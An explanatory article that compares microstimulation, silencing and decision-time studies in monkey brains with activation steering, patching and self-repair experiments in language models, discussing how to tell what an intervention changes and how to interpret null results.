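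The vector w and the number k come from training, and α sets the overall strength. Tokens for which w · h + k is negative receive no push. This method outperformed constant steering on three benchmarks, especially when the comparison required coherent text. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained the steering vector, so better timing may account for only part of the gain.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which compares each activation's position along the steering direction with a boundary between desired and undesired text. One version reflects every activation on the wrong side across the boundary, so the tokens furthest on the wrong side change most. If the boundary is at 0, a token at −3 moves to +3, one at −0.2 moves to +0.2, and one at +1 doesn't move.

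Both methods use a rule to determine whether to add a signal. The rule resembles the gate that Seidemann and colleagues inferred in the monkey, but that gate acts after the signal is added. The experimenter adds the signal at a fixed time, and later stages admit or block it.

Token order is a poor guide to timing in some newer models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in masked tokens across the whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Each token can draw on later ones, so tokens before the user's prompt can contain information about it, unlike in an ordinary transformer. The positions considered therefore include those just before the prompt as well as just after it. A complete test of timing in a diffusion model would have to vary the pass as well as the layer and the position.

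### Testing layers and tokens together

A steering experiment that varies only the layer can miss a site because it uses the wrong tokens, and one that varies only the tokens can miss it because it uses the wrong layer. The remedy is a grid that covers both. For the question about restaurant reviews, an experimenter could build one as follows:

1. Write many prompts from one template, so that a given position has the same role in each.
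2. Pair each prompt with another that has more favorable reviews.
3. At one layer and position, patch in the activation from the more favorable prompt and measure the change in the log-odds of "yes".
4. Divide by b to express the change as a number of favorable reviews.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

Patching is the better tool for a first pass because it supplies an activation that the model itself produces at that place. A steering vector from one layer may fail at another simply because the model represents the reviews in a different direction there. The results might look like this invented example, in which the more favorable prompt has a balance of reviews that is higher by 4:

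| Layer | All review tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The two zeros have different causes. At layer 4, the last prompt token has not yet received any information about the reviews, so patching it transfers almost nothing. At layer 20, the review tokens still contain the information, but the last prompt token has already received what determines the answer. An experimenter who tested only the review tokens at layer 20 would wrongly conclude that their content has no influence on the answer.

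The 4.0 at the bottom right also needs careful interpretation. A patch at the last prompt token in a late layer carries over nearly everything that determines the next word, so it would succeed for almost any question. Its success shows that the information has reached that token by that layer, but not where the model weighed the reviews. The layers where the effect moves from one column to the other are more informative.

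With 32 layers and 20 tokens, patching each token at each layer takes 640 runs for each pair of prompts. Testing eight layers and five groups of tokens takes only 40, and the experimenter can then test more finely where the effect changes. Patching tokens in groups also guards against missing information that several tokens carry, because patching only one of them may have little effect while the others still supply the original version.

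Once the grid shows where the answer depends on the reviews, the experimenter can build a steering vector for each promising cell and scale it to match the size of the change that the patch produced there. If patching works in a cell but steering doesn't, the timing is right but the vector or its strength is wrong.

In a brain experiment, each additional condition leaves fewer trials for the others. Suppose a monkey completes 1,000 trials at a site. With three time windows and a control, each condition gets 250 trials. With seven windows and a control, each gets 125, and the uncertainty of each estimate grows by about 40 percent. Experimenters therefore have to narrow down the windows by recording first. Afraz and colleagues could narrow theirs because earlier studies had measured when IT neurons begin to respond.

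## Does the intervention change the evidence, the decision or only the answer?

Varying the moment of an intervention shows when a site matters, but not what the intervention changes there. A current in MT might add to the evidence for upward motion, bring the monkey closer to an upward decision before the evidence comes in, or make an upward answer more likely after the decision. All three would raise the share of upward choices, and they could shift the psychometric function by the same amount. An experimenter therefore needs a second measurement whose expected result differs between these explanations. Decision time has been the most useful such measurement in monkeys.

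### Evidence that accumulates to a bound

Monkeys judge the direction of moving dots more accurately when they watch for longer. When they can answer at any time, they take longer to judge weak motion than strong motion. *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006) explains both facts with one model. At each moment, the dots supply a little noisy evidence for one direction and against the other. The monkey adds this evidence to a running total and decides once the total reaches one of two fixed bounds, +A for the preferred direction or −A for the opposite direction.

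In each millisecond, the new evidence is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of kx, where x is the percentage of correlated dots and k is the monkey's sensitivity to them. If the total starts at zero, then

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2Akx))

T = (A/(kx)) × tanh(Akx)

where P is the probability of reaching +A first, T is the average decision time and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The formula for P is the logistic formula that experimenters already used for choices, with b = 2Ak. A higher bound makes the monkey more accurate but slower.

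For one monkey, Hanks and colleagues estimated A at 13.4 and k at 0.0056. These values give a decision time of 180 milliseconds with no net motion and 78 milliseconds when 30 percent of the dots are correlated. The full reaction time is about half a second longer because it also includes steps other than the decision, such as starting the eye movement.

An intervention could either add to the evidence at every moment, as extra correlated dots would, or add a fixed amount to the total, giving one direction a head start. In the table, which uses the values for that monkey, the two interventions are sized to have the same effect on choices when the dots have no net motion.

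| | No current | Evidence worth 2.3% correlated dots | Head start of 16.9% of the way to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred choices at x = −10% | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| Preferred choices at x = 0% | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Preferred choices at x = +10% | 82% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision time, preferred choices at x = +10% | 152 ms | 142 ms | 132 ms |
| Decision time, opposite choices at x = −10% | 152 ms | 162 ms | 169 ms |

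An experimenter could hardly tell from the choices alone which intervention had taken place, but could tell from the times, because the head start changes them almost twice as much.

### Slower decisions against the current

In 2003, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen repeated the random-dot experiment but let two monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. On a random half of the trials, they applied a 5-microampere current in MT from when the dots appeared until the monkey moved its eyes. The current biased choices toward the site's preferred direction at 15 of 20 sites, and they analyzed response times at those 15.

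The current sped up choices of the preferred direction by 39 milliseconds in one monkey and 37 in the other, and delayed choices of the opposite direction by 44 and 58 milliseconds. The monkeys still chose the opposite direction on about a third of the trials with current, and the delay shows that the current affected those trials too. This is strong evidence against the idea that the current forces the choice on some trials and does nothing on the rest, because opposite choices would then have taken their usual time.

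The delay also suggests that evidence for one direction counts against the other. Suppose instead that each direction had a separate total, and the current sped up only the total for the preferred direction. The opposite total could then win only when it grew unusually fast, so opposite choices would have come sooner. MT neurons with opposite preferences hardly inhibit one another, so a later stage probably subtracts the evidence for one direction from the evidence for the other.

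If the current adds evidence, decisions should be slowest when the motion cancels that evidence, not when the dots have no net motion. The experimenters found this in both monkeys. Based on the monkeys' choices, the current added evidence equivalent to 13.7 percent correlated dots in one monkey and 27.7 percent in the other. Based on their decision times, the figures were 11.6 and 17.4 percent. The two estimates were strongly correlated across sites (r = 0.97). The current also seemed to add some noise, especially in the second monkey.

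When the dots moved in the preferred direction but the monkey chose the opposite one, the current delayed its choice by 45 milliseconds on average. The simplest version of the model predicts that extra evidence for the preferred direction would make these errors faster, because errors in that version take as long as correct choices at the same motion strength. A head start would have delayed the errors, but extra evidence might also have delayed them if the strength of the monkey's evidence varied from trial to trial.

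### A head start in LIP

Neurons in LIP fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. As the monkey watches the dots, the neurons for each of the two lights fire more as evidence for that light accumulates and less as evidence for the other does. Just before the monkey looks at that light, their firing reaches about the same level, whatever the strength of the motion. A running total with a bound would behave this way, but the neurons might only reflect a total that the brain computes elsewhere.

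Hanks and colleagues tested this by stimulating 24 LIP sites, 12 in each of two monkeys, with currents of 10 to 20 microamperes. They placed one light in the region where neurons near the electrode tip responded, and kept the dots and the other light outside it. The current therefore acted on neurons that responded to the location of one possible answer, not the location of the dots.

The current made the monkeys choose the neurons' light only slightly more often. The increase was what one would expect if 2.1 percent more of the dots had moved toward that light for one monkey, and 1.0 percent more for the other. The current had a larger effect on how long the monkeys took to choose, at least in the first monkey. It sped up that monkey's choices of the neurons' light as much as 4.3 percent more correlated dots would have, and slowed its choices of the other light by the equivalent of a 7.7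 percent change in the dots. The current slowed choices of the other light at 23 of the 24 sites.

The experimenters also had to check whether the current had only changed how the eyes move. On some trials, the monkey had no motion to judge and just looked at a single light when told to. The current never triggered an eye movement on these trials. The average reaction time was 221 milliseconds, and the current changed it by 1.4 milliseconds for one location of the light and 0.7 for the other, neither of which differed significantly from zero.

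Hanks and colleagues then fitted the model to the choices and times together, allowing the current to add evidence, give a head start or do both. For MT, they used data from the earlier experiment, which included one of the same monkeys.

| Site and monkey | Added evidence (correlated dots) | Head start (share of the way to the bound) |
|---|---|---|
| MT, monkey B | 9.3% | −1.2% |
| LIP, monkey B | 0.5% | 16.9% |
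| LIP, monkey S | −0.3% | 4.7% |

The larger number in each row is significantly different from zero when judged against the other kind of effect. In the model, stimulating MT works almost entirely by adding evidence, and stimulating LIP works almost entirely by giving a head start. This fits the idea that MT supplies the evidence and LIP holds the total. It also explains why stimulating LIP has a smaller effect on choices, even though LIP is closer to the final answer. The head start is added to the total only once, while the evidence added in MT accumulates for as long as the monkey watches.

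A rough calculation supports this for monkey B but not for monkey S. In monkey B, the current in MT had about the same effect as 10 percent more correlated dots, which would raise an average MT neuron's firing by about 5 impulses per second. While the monkey decided, the firing of its LIP neurons rose by 27 impulses per second, from 42 to 69. If the current also added 5 impulses per second in LIP, it would provide 5/27, or 18.5 percent, of that rise, close to the fitted 16.9 percent. For monkey S, the same calculation gives a head start of 10.5 percent, which is above the range of 0.6 to 8.8 percent that the data support.

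The comparison between areas uses data from monkey B alone, because only LIP was stimulated in monkey S. The currents differed between the experiments, and the LIP current may have traveled backward along axons to other areas that also carry decision signals. The fits included response times only for correct choices, so they do not explain the slow errors in the MT experiment.

In the model, giving one answer a head start by adding a fixed amount to the total is mathematically the same as lowering the bound for that answer and raising it for the other. The fit therefore can't show whether the current made the evidence gathered so far seem stronger or made the monkey more ready to look at one of the lights. It also can't show whether the monkey needs LIP to decide, because testing that would require silencing the area.

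### The same prediction for confidence

If the current in MT acts like extra motion, it should also change how sure the monkey is. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, tested this at 63 sites in MT and neighboring area MST. A third light sometimes came on after the dots disappeared. Looking at it earned a small but certain reward, while judging the direction earned a larger reward, but only if the judgment was correct. Without current, monkeys chose the certain reward most often when the motion was weak or brief.

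With current, they chose it most often when motion in the opposite direction roughly canceled the current's effect. They chose it less often than without current when the dots moved in the preferred direction, and more often when the dots moved the other way. Across sites, the shift in these choices correlated strongly with the shift in direction judgments (r = 0.87).

Fetsch and colleagues estimated the current's effect from the choices of the certain reward alone. Without further adjustment, this estimate predicted the monkeys' judgments of direction on trials with current well. In separate sessions, they added real motion to the dots instead of stimulating, and this shifted both kinds of choice in the same way as the current had. The current differed from added motion mainly in making the monkeys slightly less sensitive to the dots, as a small increase in noise would.

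### Does a language model have a reaction time?

A model that answers directly passes every question through the same number of layers, so it has no reaction time that could depend on the evidence. A model that writes out its reasoning first can take more or less time, and the number of tokens it writes is an obvious substitute for reaction time.

A model's written reasoning is a poor parallel for a monkey's decision process when evidence arrives piece by piece. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. This resembles the random-dot task because a running total, adding 1 for one letter and subtracting 1 for the other, solves it perfectly. When the models answered directly, their answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were close to guesses. When they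 reasoned first, they weighted all positions almost equally, apparently by going back and recounting. Their reasoning grew markedly longer with more letters but only a little shorter when one letter was clearly ahead. A monkey's decision time depends strongly on how clear the evidence is, so a change in a model's reasoning length doesn't mean the same thing as a change in a monkey's decision time.

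An experiment on tool use shows the difficulty. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for tool use from activations recorded before a model began to reason. They then steered a four-billion-parameter Qwen model against its original choice. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on one benchmark.

| Steering | Outcome | Cases | Tokens without steering | Tokens with steering |
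|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the tool | Choice changed | 45 | 537 | 741 |
| Away from the tool | Choice unchanged | 55 | 208 | 477 |
| Toward the tool | Choice changed | 62 | 420 | 735 |
| Toward the tool | Choice unchanged | 38 | 158 | 156 |

The second row resembles the delayed choices in monkeys, since steering more than doubled the length of the reasoning even when the model's choice stayed the same. But the last row shows no such effect. The model also reasoned longer when steering changed its choice, whereas the current in MT sped up the choices it favored. Those cases had needed longer reasoning even before steering, so they may have been closer decisions.

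Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the choice, so the effect on choices depended on which vector was used. To interpret the reasoning lengths, an experimenter would need to know whether an unrelated vector of the same size also makes the reasoning longer.

### What the written reasoning can reveal

The content of the model's reasoning is a second thing to measure. If steering changes the evidence, the model should state something false and draw a conclusion that follows from it, whereas a model with only its answer changed should state the facts correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from them.

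In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found both patterns when they steered five models toward answering "yes" or "no", using vectors built from activations recorded before the reasoning. In one case, the steered model supported its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. In other cases, models listed true facts and then contradicted them. As the steering coefficient increased, more responses contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow even from that premise, which suggests a general breakdown.

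A false premise in the model's output is weaker support than it seems for the claim that the intervention changed the evidence. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token the model wrote, so it could have changed the premises and the answer separately. The model might also have computed "yes" first and then written a premise to support it.

Steering only part of the response helps to separate these possibilities. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did this with a vector for fear, which changed how models weighed risky choices. Steering only during the reasoning, and not during the final answer, did not reliably reduce the overall shift, so the vector did not need to act on the answer directly. The opposite test would steer only the answer.

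### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

Decision times and confidence are useful in monkeys because the accumulation model makes definite predictions about them. A similar test of a language model requires a task in which changing an internal state has an equally definite consequence. Shih and colleagues created one by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each. Part of that state could take only two values, and whether a move changed it depended on the moves before it, so the model had to keep track of this value.

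They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the value. The edit moved the activation from the average for one value toward the average for the other, within a set of 16 directions, and did not change the written token. If the model computes from the edited activation, it should apply the next move to the new value.

Suppose the value is 1 and a move either flips it or keeps it. The next value the model writes depends on what the edit did:

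| Next move | No edit | Edit changes the stored value to 0 | Edit pushes the answer toward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a "flip" move alone, an experimenter would see the same changed answer whether the intervention changed the state or acted directly on the answer. Only the second move distinguishes these two cases.

Shih and colleagues ran two versions of the task with different rules. The model wrote the value that followed from the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version and 91 percent in the other. Edits in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, produced that value in only about 2 percent of cases. When they kept the edit but swapped the next move, the model's prediction changed to match the new move. The share of answers that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the alternative by 57 and 68 percentage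 points in the two versions.

They also checked that the edit doesn't carry the next answer along with the state. They copied in an activation from another run, where the same state had led to a different next value because a different move followed. The model applied the move in its own prompt 80 percent of the time in one version and 90 percent in the other. The rest of the time, it repeated the other run's result.

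Only models trained to write the intermediate states used the edited value, and a Mistral model trained in the same way did so in 93 and 94 percent of cases. The edit did not redirect the computation in models that had learned to give only the final state or had no training on the task. Yet the value was perfectly decodable at the edited token in every model, since it was the token the model had just read. The result shows that a language model can hold a value that an experimenter can rewrite, but not how often models do this without such training.

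### Steering that does not recreate the natural state

Shih and colleagues next asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which come from the average output of a few attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. On the task with moves, a function vector produced the intended next value in 64 percent of new cases, not far from the edit's 80 percent. Yet at most 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the value. Two interventions can thus affect the output similarly while changing the activation in largely different ways. Swapping the next move after steering would show whether later layers turn the function vector into a change of state.

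For everyday tasks, there is no known rule for predicting what a changed state will do, so the experimenters tested a weaker prediction. They gave a Qwen model examples of verbs changed from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of English words translated into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding the function vector to the shuffled prompts restored the correct answers.

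If the vector works by recreating the activation that the intact prompt produces, then copying in that natural activation at the same layer should also work. Adding the vector at natural scale, shortened to the length of the difference between the two prompts' activations, should work too. As a reference, Shih and colleagues copied in the natural activations at that layer and every later one, which gave the correct answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table gives the average effects as percentages of the reference effect.

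| Intervention at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |

Both predictions failed. The vectors worked only at full length, which was 77 times the natural scale in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Departures this large may or may not matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside a network's usual range, and that some of these shifts are harmless while others mislead the experimenter about how the network normally works.

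The natural activation may have failed partly because it was copied in at too early a layer. The function vectors came from heads in layers 16 to 18 of the Qwen model and layer 13 of the Llama model, but the experimenters added them at layers 7 and 8. At those layers, the last token's activation may not yet contain much information about the task, in which case copying it would transfer little. Repeating the comparison at each layer would show whether the natural activation becomes effective once those heads have acted. Even so, the result rules out the simplest account, that the vector restores the activation the model would normally have at that point.

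Shih and colleagues ran two more tests to narrow down what the vector does. In the first, they added it at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect disappeared unless they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract it, so the models don't quickly turn the vector into a state of their own. In the second, the models answered with arbitrary labels, and the researchers switched which label was correct. Without steering, the models' answers mostly followed the switch, but the effect of steering did not, so the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer".

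The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the task's own vector produced 82 percent of the reference effect, while four other vectors of the same length produced between −32 and 9 percent. In Qwen, the task's own vector produced 54 percent, but a different task's vector produced 67 percent, and two vectors based on natural activation changes produced 61 percent each. Only a vector in a random direction was clearly weaker, at 18 percent.

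The experiments tested each model on only one task, at one layer and with one coefficient, so the difference in selectivity between the Qwen and Llama models could come from any of these rather than from the models themselves. For example, changing a verb's tense may be easier to trigger than translating it. The experimenters also picked settings where steering worked well, so the results don't show how it behaves in general. Running both tasks in both models at several layers would separate the explanations.

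### Predicting a second consequence

The experiments on monkeys and models share a method. The experimenter finds an intervention that changes the answer, lists the possible explanations, and looks for something else that they predict differently. For MT and LIP this was decision time, and for the stored value it was the result of a different next move.

The method can also give a clear negative result. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applied a similar test to models that answer questions about images. In 384 trials, the experimenters replaced an activation with one from a run that had a different intermediate result. The models never gave the output that the remaining step would produce from that result. The replacements did have some effect on the models, so counting changed outputs alone could have suggested that the experiment had worked.

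Often nobody knows the rule that a model applies to its internal state. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares states by how the model responds to many possible next instructions, such as to compare, invert or check something. Two states that give the same answer now count as different if they lead to different answers later. The method correctly classified 14 of 16 small networks whose internal organization the experimenters knew. In one of the two errors, it found a state shared between operations in a network that had none.

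A simple version of the same test works for restaurant reviews. Suppose a steering vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a restaurant is good. The experimenter could then apply the same vector and ask whether the restaurant is one to avoid. The vector should make "yes" less likely if it changes the evidence, but more likely if it favors the word "yes".

Comparing the restaurant with a second one would show how much the vector changes the evidence. Say the first restaurant has two more favorable reviews than unfavorable ones, a balance of 2, and the vector has the same effect on the original question as three more favorable reviews. The steered model should then treat the first restaurant as having a balance of 5, preferring it to a restaurant with a balance of 4 but not to one with a balance of 6. The experimenter would add the vector only at the tokens of the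 first restaurant's reviews, to avoid raising both restaurants' balances.

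## What can be concluded when an intervention changes nothing?

A null site is one where an intervention produces no measurable change in behavior, but this doesn't by itself show that the site is irrelevant. Newsome and colleagues found no significant effect at about half of the direction-tuned sites they stimulated in MT, an area that their monkeys clearly used to judge motion. A null result has at least six possible explanations, and each calls for a different test.

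| Possible cause | Test in a brain | Test in a model |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention missed its target | Record nearby neurons during the intervention | Check that the activation changed, and compare the change with the site's natural scale |
| The task doesn't use the site | Try another task at the same site | Apply the same edit to a different question |
| The timing was wrong | Vary when the current starts | Vary the layer and the token position |
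| Other parts compensated | Compare the first trials with later ones | Hold later components at their original outputs |
| The measure was too coarse | Measure decision time or confidence | Read log-odds instead of counting changed answers |
| The site plays no part | Rule out the other causes, with enough trials to exclude any effect that would matter | The same, with enough prompts |

Experiments described earlier illustrate several of these causes. Current at the same MT sites biased coarse depth judgments but not fine ones. A gate beyond MT blocked signals that arrived at the wrong time. In LIP, current affected one monkey's decision times more than its choices, so an experimenter who recorded only choices might have missed the effect.

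An intervention can also have no detectable effect because it narrowly missed its target. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, experimenters injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one of the face patches. The animals became worse at detecting faces but not significantly worse at detecting bodies or shoes. When the injections went beside the patch and overlapped it by only 9.6 percent, the drop in face detection was weak and not significant. Without a map of the patch, an experimenter could have concluded that this region doesn't matter for faces. In a model, a programming error can lead to the same kind of false conclusion, for example if the code edits a copy of the activation that later layers never use.

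Experimenters also publish fewer negative results than positive ones. Cicmil and Krug suggest that this may be because the validity of a negative result is harder to judge. They found no reports of current in the primary visual cortex biasing judgments of a visual stimulus, and could not tell whether experimenters had tried and failed to produce this effect or had never tried.

### How often does stimulating the human cortex evoke anything?

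Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, counted the sites where stimulation had no effect as well as those where it did. They used ten years of clinical records from 67 patients with epilepsy, in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. A neurologist stimulated 1,537 sites at 2 to 10 milliamperes while the patients rested and reported any change in their body or experience. A site counted as silent only if the patient still noticed nothing after the neurologist had raised the current as far as safety allowed.

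Stimulation had an effect at 573 sites, or 37 percent. The rate depended on which of seven large networks of the cortex the site belonged to.

| Network | Sites | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor (touch and movement) | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 24% |
| Default (memory and mind-wandering, among others) | 419 | 21% |

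Weaker currents don't explain the low rate in the default network. The highest current at silent sites averaged 6.6 milliamperes there and 6.7 in the somatomotor network. Patients also reported an effect on 11 of 116 sham trials, in which the neurologist delivered no current. If they made false reports equally often at sites where current truly had no effect, the real rate in the default network would be about 12 percent. But one patient made five of the 11 false reports, so this correction is uncertain.

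"Silent" here means that a resting patient noticed nothing. The patients had no task, so a current that could change a close judgment would have gone unnoticed unless it also caused a sensation or a movement. Fox and colleagues' map shows where stimulation changes experience by itself, and a silent site could still contribute to a decision. *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, an account of the project, suggests that the map could still help explain why implanted electrodes have often failed to relieve psychiatric illness.

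### When silencing and stimulation disagree

Stimulating a site shows what added activity there can do, while silencing it shows whether a behavior needs the site's normal activity. The two methods seemed to give opposite results in LIP. Hanks and colleagues had shifted monkeys' decisions about motion by stimulating LIP, but Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found that monkeys decided about as well when it was silenced.

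Katz and colleagues first measured how closely neurons' firing followed the monkeys' choices. They used choice probability, which compares two trials with the same stimulus but different choices. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial ending in the neuron's preferred choice, and 0.5 means no relation. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so recordings alone would suggest that LIP matters more.

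After six injections of muscimol in MT, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion, measured as the slope of the psychometric function, fell by 68.5 percent. After 21 injections in LIP, it fell by 3.7 percent, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.16), and the curve did not shift measurably to either side.

Several checks make this null result stronger than most. Electrodes near the injection confirmed in every session that the neurons had gone silent, and Katz and colleagues estimate that the drug silenced tissue out to at least 2.5 millimeters from the injection. They also gave the monkeys a second task, in which two targets flashed and the animal could look at either one for a reward. Silencing LIP reduced choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere by an average of 8.9 percent. This task was a positive control, a test in which a working intervention should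 have an effect.

The statistics also exclude a loss of sensitivity as large as the one in MT. They imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −9 to +2 percent for the change in sensitivity, and the loss in MT lies far outside it. The interval for a sideways shift of the curve is wider, at about 10 percent in either direction, so the result is weaker evidence against a bias than against a loss of sensitivity.

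In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) later found a bias after silencing LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before.

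The bias then faded. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first correct on about 60 percent of trials when the correct answer was on the affected side, and 80 to 100 percent when it was on the other side. After about 500 trials, the difference had almost disappeared. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

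The neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still favored treats on the unaffected side when offered one on each side. They had compensated in the task they were practicing but not when choosing between treats.

Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues, and suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working to weaken the effect or speed up compensation. Compensation at the same speed in both experiments can't be the whole explanation, because Katz and colleagues found no early deficit when they tracked performance through each session, which in 13 sessions included testing during the injection. The tasks also differed, and Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving patterns in the earlier experiment may have given monkeys less reason to accumulate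 evidence over time. Making the larger injections during the earlier task would distinguish between these explanations.

Brain imaging suggests where the compensation might come from. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues, who silenced LIP in one hemisphere and scanned monkeys as they chose between targets. The monkeys were biased against the affected side, but when they chose it anyway, activity increased in several other areas of both hemispheres. Silencing one of those areas along with LIP would test whether the increase made these choices possible.

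### Compensation within a third of a second

Even an intervention on MT can appear to have no effect if the experimenter averages over the wrong trials. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a virus to give MT neurons a light-sensitive pump that quiets them under red light. A thin optical fiber lit only a small cluster of neurons with similar preferred directions. On a random half of trials, the light came on with the moving dots.

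Suppressing the neurons with light should push choices away from their preferred direction, and at first it did. In the first 500 trials of a session, the light had the same effect as removing 3.5 percent of correlated dots in that direction. Later in the session the effect was 0.7 percent, indistinguishable from zero, although the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly as before.

The effect also depended on how long the dots were visible, which varied randomly between trials. In early trials, the shift was 4.7 percent when the motion was brief and 0.6 percent when it lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds. The light suppressed the first part of the neurons' response equally in both cases. The monkeys can't have learned from lost rewards to ignore the affected neurons, because they earned slightly more on trials with light. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later stages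 detect that the suppressed activity is unreliable and use other sources instead, at first only after a few hundred milliseconds and eventually from the start of the trial.

By contrast, when they reanalyzed earlier microstimulation data from one of the monkeys, they found that the effects of current had stayed stable throughout the session. Missing activity may be easier to compensate for than added activity, but the two experiments also used different methods, light in one and current in the other. If the asymmetry is general, it would help explain why stimulating and silencing the same area can give different results.

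### Self-repair in language models

When a component's contribution to a language model is removed, later components can make up for the loss within a single run. Researchers discovered this through ablation, for example by setting a component's output to zero or to its average. The model can't learn to work around the loss over hundreds of prompts, because its weights stay fixed while it runs.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. They found that this kind of compensation, or self-repair, was common but incomplete. It varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot, so that the original answer scored higher than it had before the ablation.

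Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that can partly offset the removal of a component, one of which is normalization. Suppose that all components together contribute 80 toward an answer, 20 of it from one head, and that the model divides the total by the length of the final activation, which is 10. The answer's score is then 8. Removing the head lowers the total to 60, which would give a score of 6 if the length stayed the same. But the removal also shortens the activation, say to 9, so the score is about 6.7. Normalization has made up a third of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

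In the other mechanism, neurons normally offset part of the head's effect. If a head adds 3 to an answer's score and these neurons respond by subtracting 1, ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2. To measure the head's own contribution, an experimenter can ablate it while holding all later components at their outputs from the intact run. The score then falls by 3. A large drop with later components held fixed but a small one otherwise indicates self-repair, though experimenters can't run this test on a brain because they can't hold the rest of it fixed.

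Self-repair can also weaken steering, since later layers can cancel an added vector just as they can replace a missing one. Larger models may be harder to steer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ali and colleagues that contrastive steering became less effective as models grew.

### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

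McKenzie and colleagues studied a form of recovery that is visible in the model's text. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. At every token the model wrote, they added the direction of an SAE feature unrelated to the request. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

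A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. A response counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one case, a feature for body positions made a Llama model explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again. Its score rose from 0 to 75 even though the steering continued.

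The 70-billion-parameter Llama model started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses started over. The experimenters tested only one large model and chose its steering layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, so the comparison between models is less certain than it appears. The scoring also misses responses that drift back to the topic without explicitly mentioning the change.

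To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers gave the unsteered Llama model the off-topic beginning of a steered response and let it continue. It started over in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same requests. About 95 percent of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model start over, and it doesn't need to detect the added vector.

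Why the model stays on topic after restarting is harder to explain. Under continued steering, its text scored 54.5 for relevance after a natural restart, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic beginning supplied by the experimenters, and 8.7 with no beginning. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or the model might counteract the steering vector internally.

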